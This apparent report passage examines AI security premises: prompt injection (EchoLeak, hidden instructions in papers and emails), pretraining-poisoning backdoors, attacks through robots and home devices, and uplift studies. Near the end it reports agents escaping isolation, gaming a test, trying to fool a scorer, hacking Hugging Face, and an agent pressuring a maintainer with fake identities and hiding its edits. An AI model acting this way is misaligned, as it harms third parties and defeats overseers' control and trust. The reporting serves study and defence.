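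The person who started the agent chose its task, such as tidying up a server, but did not choose the command that deleted the backups.

### Why a stranger's text can take over

An agent also reads text written by people other than its user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to research a holiday, and the agent finds harmful instructions hidden in a review of a hotel or apartment.

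Rescorla gives an even simpler case. A user asks a model to rate a paper from 1 to 10, and the paper begins with an instruction to always rate it a 10. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions of this kind in 18 papers on a public preprint site, including demands for a positive review. It isn't clear how well they worked.

The difficulty arises because the wrapper joins the user's request and the paper, which are separate files on the user's computer, into one sequence of tokens before passing them to the model. Draper's whistle exploited the same weakness in telephone networks, which carried commands on the same channel as callers' voices until the companies moved the commands to a separate one. Database programmers can similarly send a query and a customer's name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

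Language models have no separate channel for outside text. Developers put markers around this text and train the model to treat it only as information, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions inside the markers. An attacker can still keep looking for wording that it will follow.

A strict rule against following instructions in an email wouldn't work either, because people want agents to do that. Someone may ask an agent to read a message from a colleague and send whatever documents the colleague needs. The agent then has to judge whether the request is reasonable, and a skilled fraudster will make it look reasonable. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. A filter that looks for phrases like "ignore your previous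 instructions" will miss these attacks.

Companies attack their own agents to find weaknesses. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train language models as automated attackers that look for prompt injections that lead to harmful actions, such as sending emails or making bank transactions. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one result, in which an email planted in a user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the agent scanned the inbox to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a later version of the agent against such attacks but said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

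### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches and summarizes a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct in *EchoLeak* how an outsider could have exploited it. The outsider sends an employee one email that looks like an ordinary business message. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal company documents. Its answer then includes confidential information in a form that the employee's software sends to the outsider's server when displaying the answer. The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most what looks like a broken image.

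Displaying Copilot's answer was enough to leak information, even though Copilot couldn't send emails by itself. A person started the process by asking a question, but no one chose to act on the answer, and the information would have been leaked before anyone had finished reading the answer.

Security researchers at Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and Aim Labs made it public on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real company, so EchoLeak shows only that such an attack was possible. A sceptic could also call its discovery and repair a success for ordinary security work.

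That is a fair point about this particular vulnerability. But Microsoft already had a filter for prompt injection, a filter that removed links, and restrictions on where the software could fetch images from, and the researchers got past all three. The underlying problem remains wherever a model processes a stranger's email and a company's secrets as one text.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also influence a model before anyone uses it. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text there, hoping a later model will learn something harmful from it. One aim is to create a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

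In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not enough. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

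For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. At the 0.1% that earlier experiments used, an attacker would have needed around 155,000 documents of the same length. Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages, though an attacker would still have to get them into the training data.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

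In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean post-training data. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path that could already exist on the victim's computer, so the attacker would never need to contact the agent.

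In the version that worked best, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests containing the trigger. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Without the trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability, so a company that tested such a model in the usual way would have had no reason to suspect it.

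A poisoning rate of 0.1% is high, since it amounts to 100 million tokens in this experiment. But the attack sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. These models are all small by commercial standards, and big companies filter their data, so nobody has shown that an outsider could do this to a leading product. It is worrying, though, that the larger models in the experiment were easier to poison.

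### Robots that take instructions in text

Smith also wrote in 2023 that robots do not act by reading text. A few months later, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm by generating text.

The researchers started with a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further on recordings of robots at work. They wrote each movement as eight whole numbers, with one for whether to stop, six for how far the robot's hand should move and turn, and one for the gripper. The model generates these numbers just as it would generate words, and a program converts them into motion. Then the camera takes another picture and the model runs again, so this is an agent's loop with an arm as the tool. The model also kept some of what it had learned from the web, and it chose a rock when the researchers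 asked for something that could serve as a hammer.

Some later models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, use a second network to produce smooth motion directly instead of writing movements as text. This suits robots that need many commands a second. Smith's sentence fits the last step of these systems better, but they still build on a language model and take instructions in words. By 2025 Google DeepMind and the robot maker Figure were also running robots on vision-language-action models.

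An ordinary language model can control a robot by calling the robot's functions as tools. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got a commercial robot dog that worked this way to carry out harmful instructions that its safeguards should have refused. Language models can control other equipment in the same way. In 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair planted instructions in a calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini open window shutters and switch on a boiler in an apartment they used for testing.

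These were demonstrations by researchers, and a robot's body limits the damage it can do. Language models have been able to give robots instructions since 2023, though how well the robots work is a separate question.

### A map of the attack surface

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether the target is the user, the model or a third party. These categories overlap for agents, because someone who takes control of the model can then harm anyone whose files or accounts it can reach. The attack surface, meaning all the points where someone can make a system cause or suffer harm, therefore has to include both the connections that bring input to the model and those through which it acts.

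| Connection | Possible harm | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Model → files | Deleted or stolen data | The coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups |
| Model → accounts | Lost messages, or messages in the user's name | The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails |
| Model → money | Unwanted purchases and transfers | OpenAI's automated attackers look for ways to trigger bank transactions, but these are tests and not thefts |
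| Model → networks | Break-ins on other people's computers | OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 |
| Model → industrial equipment | Damage, injury, loss of power or water | The closest case is domestic: the boiler that Gemini switched on |
| Model → robots | Injury, spying | The robot dog in Pennsylvania |
| Users → model | Help with something the provider tried to block | Rescorla cites researchers who got past several models' safeguards by rewriting requests as poems |
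| Web pages → model | An agent that works for a stranger | Rescorla cites demonstrations on the AI browsers Comet and Atlas |
| Emails → model | Leaked secrets | EchoLeak |
| Training data → model | False answers, hidden backdoors | Rescorla cites Russia's "Pravda" network, which publishes disinformation for models to absorb |
| Other agents → model | Errors or plans that spread between agents | OpenAI's agents left each other messages in the names of empty folders |

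An outside attacker needs a route through the model, from one of the last five rows to one of the first six. To steal data, for example, the attacker needs a way to get text in, private information that the model can read, and a way to send that information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three, and removing any one would have stopped EchoLeak, even if the model had followed every instruction in the email.

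### What it costs to make the surface smaller

Nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, so Rescorla suggests that engineers treat the model as if it were malicious and limit the damage it could do. This approach works equally well against an attacker, a backdoor or a mistake, and engineers don't have to decide whether the model intends anything.

The limits have to be outside the model. Lambert argues that instructing an agent not to delete anything puts "the control and the actor" in the same place, since the model that might delete something is also the one that has to follow the instruction. The wrapper can instead enforce the rule by refusing to carry out the call. If the coding agent's password hadn't allowed it to delete backups, the company would still have had them, whatever text the model produced.

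Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes several such limits. Gemini browses and runs code on an isolated virtual machine. Classifiers scan emails and web pages for planted instructions. No detector catches them all, so fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses it can open or send information to. A separate agent checks proposed actions, and Gemini is supposed to ask the user before taking any high-impact action.

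Every limit also takes away something useful. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails strictly apart from internal documents, and acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. An employee who wants to check a customer's complaint against the contract needs Copilot to read both together. A coding agent with no network access can't download a library it needs. Rescorla sees no way to avoid this tradeoff, because an agent's usefulness and its danger come from the same access.

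Approval takes time, and Trębacz and colleagues say that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask permission to open a web page. If the interruptions lead users to switch to Full Access, a strict default can leave them less safe than a looser one.

Auto-review attempts a compromise. In OpenAI's tests, the second model refused 99.3% of the actions that resulted from three serious kinds of prompt injection, and 90.3% of those in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. If each prompt injection independently had a 0.7% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about half the time. Trębacz and colleagues say that the system doesn't guarantee security and that testers misled it.

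These measures can't prevent every harm. As Rescorla notes, restricting an agent's tools can stop it from sending out someone's files, but it can't stop a hidden instruction from turning a negative review into a positive one, because the review is the output the user asked for. A person will read it and may believe it.

### What ordinary users now connect

By late 2026 members of the public could buy agents that connect to their email and files, although in 2023 Smith could reasonably say that connecting a chatbot to anything important would be foolish. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer and access to whatever apps the user connects. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including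 Gmail, Google Drive and the grocery service Instacart. ChatGPT has over 100 million paying subscribers, and since 2 December even those on the Plus plan can have a dot.

A dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* says that it does so without exposing the passwords to the model, a good example of a limit that doesn't inconvenience the user. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, but in this mode it can only read and can't send messages or change anything.

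Purchases require more involvement from the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, purchases through OpenAI's own wallet need both the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. Dots can also make approved purchases with cards that the user has saved on a shop's website. The article advises users to forbid their dots to send any email without approval of the exact wording, which suggests that dots can sometimes send email without that approval.

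Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that OpenAI's agent, Dot, and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both access people's emails, logins and calendar events.

The premise still mostly holds for purchases by dots, because OpenAI deliberately requires a person to approve the payment. But that requirement is a product decision, which a company can change in an update or a user can change in the settings. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses. Unless it restricts who can write to them, a stranger will be able to get text to somebody's agent by emailing it.

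## What language models add to a human attacker

The fourth premise is that a language model gives users who already want to hurt somebody nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Noah Smith relied on it in 2023 when he wrote that terrorists could find a chatbot's weapon-building advice with a determined search. The popular version is that a language model is "only a search engine".

This claim depends on the size of the uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than without it. One alarming answer from a chatbot isn't enough to show uplift, because the same answer may be in a textbook. Even if it is, the model may still help, since the textbook may be hard to understand or may not explain what to do when the first try fails.

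### How to measure uplift

As a formula, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success | model and other tools) − P(success | other tools)

If 30% of people can do a task with the internet alone and 45% can do it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Some researchers give the ratio instead, which here is 1.5.

A person can't attempt the same task for the first time both with and without a model, so in a controlled trial, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and internet access, but only one gets a model. Ideally, the graders don't know who was in which group. A large difference between large groups is then probably due to the model, but in a small trial, chance can easily create or hide a difference.

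Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a hospital, so they use substitutes such as a practice network, a written plan that experts grade, or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

A model can also help an attacker by lowering the cost of each attempt, even if it doesn't change the success rate. Suppose an attacker has $10,000 to spend, each attempt costs $1,000, and 5% of attempts succeed. The attacker can expect half a success. If a model cuts the cost to $100, the same money pays for 100 attempts, of which about five should succeed, even though the uplift per attempt is zero. Automated phishing helps criminals mainly by lowering the cost per attempt.

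A model can also lower the skill an attack requires, so more people can try it. It can save time, which matters when defenders are hurrying to install a fix. The most serious help would be enabling an attacker to do something they couldn't have done before, however much they spent. Search engines already make many crimes cheaper, easier and quicker, so the premise fails only if models add substantially to that.

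### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

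Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the major steps, such as going from studying a network to breaking into it.

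In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If four hours of Claude's work required ten minutes of a person's time, one person could in principle supervise about 25 such jobs at once.

The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

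The campaign had no control group, and state-sponsored attackers can hire skilled hackers. These attackers mostly used standard, freely available tools for testing security. A larger staff might have achieved the same results without the model, so the model most likely saved labour and time. That is still much more help than a search engine provides, because a search engine can find instructions for testing a stolen password but won't try the password on every system in a company.

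Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because well-funded professionals ran it. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and its report doesn't name the victims.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Better evidence about skill came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was unusually good at finding zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that a program's makers don't know about. The model was also good at writing exploits, which are working methods for using a vulnerability to break in.

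*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy filtered out the unimportant reports.

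The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that included this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. With no human help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of a server.

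Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same rating in 89% of cases.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview, both tried to write exploits for vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

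Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for an exploit that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had one that worked. They probably couldn't have done this overnight with a search engine. But they were engineers at an AI company, and Anthropic didn't run a trial with a control group, so the result doesn't show what a typical criminal would gain.

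Even after several thousand scans of Linux's core code, the model couldn't remotely exploit any of the flaws it found, because Linux has several layers of defence. But it did write exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine.

### The case against the alarm

Yann LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion" in a post on X quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to AISLE, a security company that had reported getting much of the same analysis from small, cheap models.

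In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport makes the argument in more detail. He points out that researchers had worried for years about hacking by language models. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given. Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days before Mythos appeared. On one well-known security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% to Opus 4.6's 66.6%, an improvement Newport considers solid but incremental.

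Newport also cites the security researcher Philo Groves, who noted that the Firefox attack used flaws Opus had found and worked only with some of the browser's security features turned off. His most striking evidence is AISLE's experiment, in which all eight existing models tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw. He concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

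The small models in AISLE's experiment had a much easier task than Mythos did. Fort acknowledges in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they received the faulty code directly, often with hints about what to look for. Mythos had to find it among hundreds of files. A reader made this objection in a comment under Newport's article, and added that Newport had counted the experiment twice, since the head of Hugging Face, whom Newport also cites, was only repeating AISLE's result.

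Fort, whose company sells a competing system, tried to answer the objection. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that had cheap models scan the entire core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD without such help, and reports that it detected the famous flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, reran the program on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion.

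So cheaper models can probably find some of the same flaws. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* distinguishes finding a vulnerability, like noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, from writing an exploit, like making a pick that opens it. The largest gap between Mythos and Opus was in writing exploits. Groves's points about the Firefox test are fair, but they don't explain the gap, because both models worked on the same flaws. Anthropic's researchers say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they worried most about the model's ability to combine such steps into complete attacks.

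Critics such as Newport also ask how much Mythos adds to earlier language models, whereas the premise is about what language models add to search engines and books. If a model costing a few dollars can find a flaw that experts overlooked for 17 years, Mythos is less special, but many more people have access to a dangerous tool. Newport accepts that language models have created serious security concerns.

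Yoshua Bengio warns in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) that downloadable models could become more dangerous than Mythos, since users can remove the models' safeguards. He estimated in April that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind American ones.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

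The history of the flaws allows a rough comparison of research before and after the latest models. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a PHP developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody had found a way to attack it, so other repairs took priority, and the developers couldn't agree on a fix. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

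Wiz, another company that worked on the flaws, said in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that proving them exploitable was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI had made it substantially easier. But skilled people still directed the work. The security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that a person at Calif, building on an older bug, decided where the AI should look. PHP2Shell is therefore much stronger evidence that models help experts than that models can replace them.

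Many people expected a disaster. Details leaked early, and Calif published a video of the attack by mistake. Another company released its fix ahead of schedule, so attackers could study it before most administrators could install it. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution.

For several days, the feared wave of break-ins didn't come. On 26 October, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attempted attacks on one laboratory's monitoring systems but no publicly known break-in at a real organisation. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had set up to be easy to exploit.

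The first confirmed break-ins were reported soon afterwards. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the security company Dream found that Chinese hackers had combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to take over 25 servers, some of them allegedly belonging to organisations linked to the US government. The attackers could go from first contact to lasting control in less than 15 minutes. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts.

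One reason is that an exploit that works in a demonstration often fails on a live server, where the memory layout and settings differ. The confirmed cases may also be an undercount. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* notes that one version of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a malicious program for investigators to find.

By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the episode had been an emergency or "mass hysteria". The discovery matters more to the premise than the size of the damage does. Experts with AI turned a neglected bug into a serious attack within days of looking, and a search engine couldn't have done that for them. There is little public evidence that the people who then broke into servers also relied on AI.

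### Biology, where a good score may not help anyone

Results from hacking don't automatically carry over to biology, because laboratory work is slow and depends on manual skill.

There was once good evidence that language models added little to what someone planning a biological attack could find online. In a trial published in January 2024, RAND had small teams plan such an attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. That was a reasonable finding about the models of 2023, but the trial was small and those models are now several generations old.

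Later models did much better on tests of knowledge. In 2025, researchers led by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

That score doesn't measure uplift, because the test didn't compare people attempting a task with and without the model. To benefit from the model's knowledge in a laboratory, a beginner must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise good advice and have the manual skill to follow it. The model may also refuse to answer. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, distinguishes what a model knows from what it will tell a would-be terrorist, and finds no apparent plans to measure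 the latter systematically.

The results of trials with people in 2025 and 2026 depended on whether the work was on paper or in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

In early 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations published a trial of biology tasks done on a computer. Beginners with access to language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (4.16 times, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, the assisted beginners beat the experts. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, so the beginners were not making full use of them. About 90% of the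 participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The largest laboratory trial had a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models for tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

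These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse with models to 6 points better, so the result is consistent with models nearly doubling the success rate. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

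Together, these trials refute the premise for planning and answering questions, at least for beginners, but not for laboratory work, where the uplift from the models of mid-2025 was probably modest and might have been zero. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a trial that takes a summer to run and months to analyse will always have tested older models. Active Site's result is therefore reassuring about 2025 but doesn't show how much help a beginner would get at the end of 2026.

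### Whether models only repeat what they have read

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos on zero-days partly because nobody has described these vulnerabilities, so a model can't find them by repeating what someone else has written. People who compare language models to search engines often believe that the models can do nothing more than that.

Mythos could still be using familiar methods on new code, and Carlini and colleagues accept that its basic techniques were well known. They add that most human hackers also reuse known techniques. If applying a standard method to an unfamiliar program is only repeating what one has read, then most human hackers do the same.

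The Chinese company Moonshot planned to let anyone download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and wanted to make it less useful to hackers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, but kept the material on general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

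After the filtering, the model kept about nine tenths of its score, which suggests it hadn't only been repeating the removed material. It still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, which NIST had already found to be better at writing exploits than the best downloadable model of June 2026. The model probably kept most of its ability because hacking depends heavily on general skills such as reading code, noticing mistakes and testing ideas. Anthropic similarly says that it didn't train Mythos specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

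The experiment doesn't show that a model could hack without being trained on text about hacking. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that Moonshot filtered the text used in the middle stage of training and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. The model may have been trained on plenty of security text in the first and largest stage, and some relevant material may have got past the filter. Because Moonshot removed text and practice tasks together, its figures can't show which mattered more.

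It also doesn't show that filtering is useless. The filtered model failed 19% of tasks, up from 9.5%, and the additional tasks it failed may have been the most dangerous ones. The scores don't measure how much the filtered model helps hackers, since nobody compared hackers who had it with hackers who didn't.

### How much defenders gain

A model that finds a flaw can help the software's owner fix it as well as help an attacker exploit it. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. When fuzzers first appeared, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now also a standard way of making software safer. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

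Defenders don't always need the most powerful model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes security companies, including AISLE, that combine several models to find bugs more cheaply. The success of cheap models is good news for defenders, but it is also worrying because criminals could use them too.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run but warn of a difficult transition. With models, finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. When Carlini's team published its report, the makers of the affected software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found. @IT reports that PHP's small security team published 15 vulnerabilities after July 2026 and had to deal with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

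A software patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into everyone else's systems. Mythos could do this work too. It picked 40 vulnerabilities that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known ones in Linux, and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

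Nearly a week after the PHP fix, Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version had installed it, and that 32.5 million were still vulnerable. Most were running PHP 7.4, which had received its last regular update four years earlier. The PHP team had released a fix for that version too, but only as source code that administrators had to build themselves.

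## Whether a system without intentions can attack

The fifth premise concerns cases where no person chose the target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having chosen it as their target, and OpenAI found out only about a week after the break-in ended. This differs from the 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese group used Claude Code against targets it had selected. According to the argument, an attack needs an intention and a language model has none, so either there was no attack or the attacker was a person.

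### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and the other was a more capable research prototype that it had no plans to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular vulnerability. An agent that exploits the vulnerability obtains a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. For the test, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

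According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI prompted the models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's report leaves out the exact prompt. In any case, the agents were assigned to hack the programs in the test, which didn't include Hugging Face.

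On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed. The best account of what the agents then did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

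Roughly 1,200 agents were found to have exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The other 500 or so used the board, where most of the talk was about ways to cheat on the test, but didn't take part in the attack. Commentators often confuse the two numbers and say that all 1,200 agents hacked Hugging Face.

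Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve, which OpenAI hadn't intended. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task in ExploitGym, so they no longer needed real solutions. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Most of their later effort went into fooling this scorer, which didn't exist. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for details of how the scorer worked.

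The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the server units that handle datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

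Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own agents, and it disclosed this publicly two days later.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity inside its network to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI took that system offline, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the message board reappeared.

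### Other incidents of 2026

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the test, some of them against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

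Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules. AISI can't be certain when the agent treated its targets as real and when it treated them as part of a test. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, at one point it continued after recognising that it was on "real GitHub", the code-sharing website.

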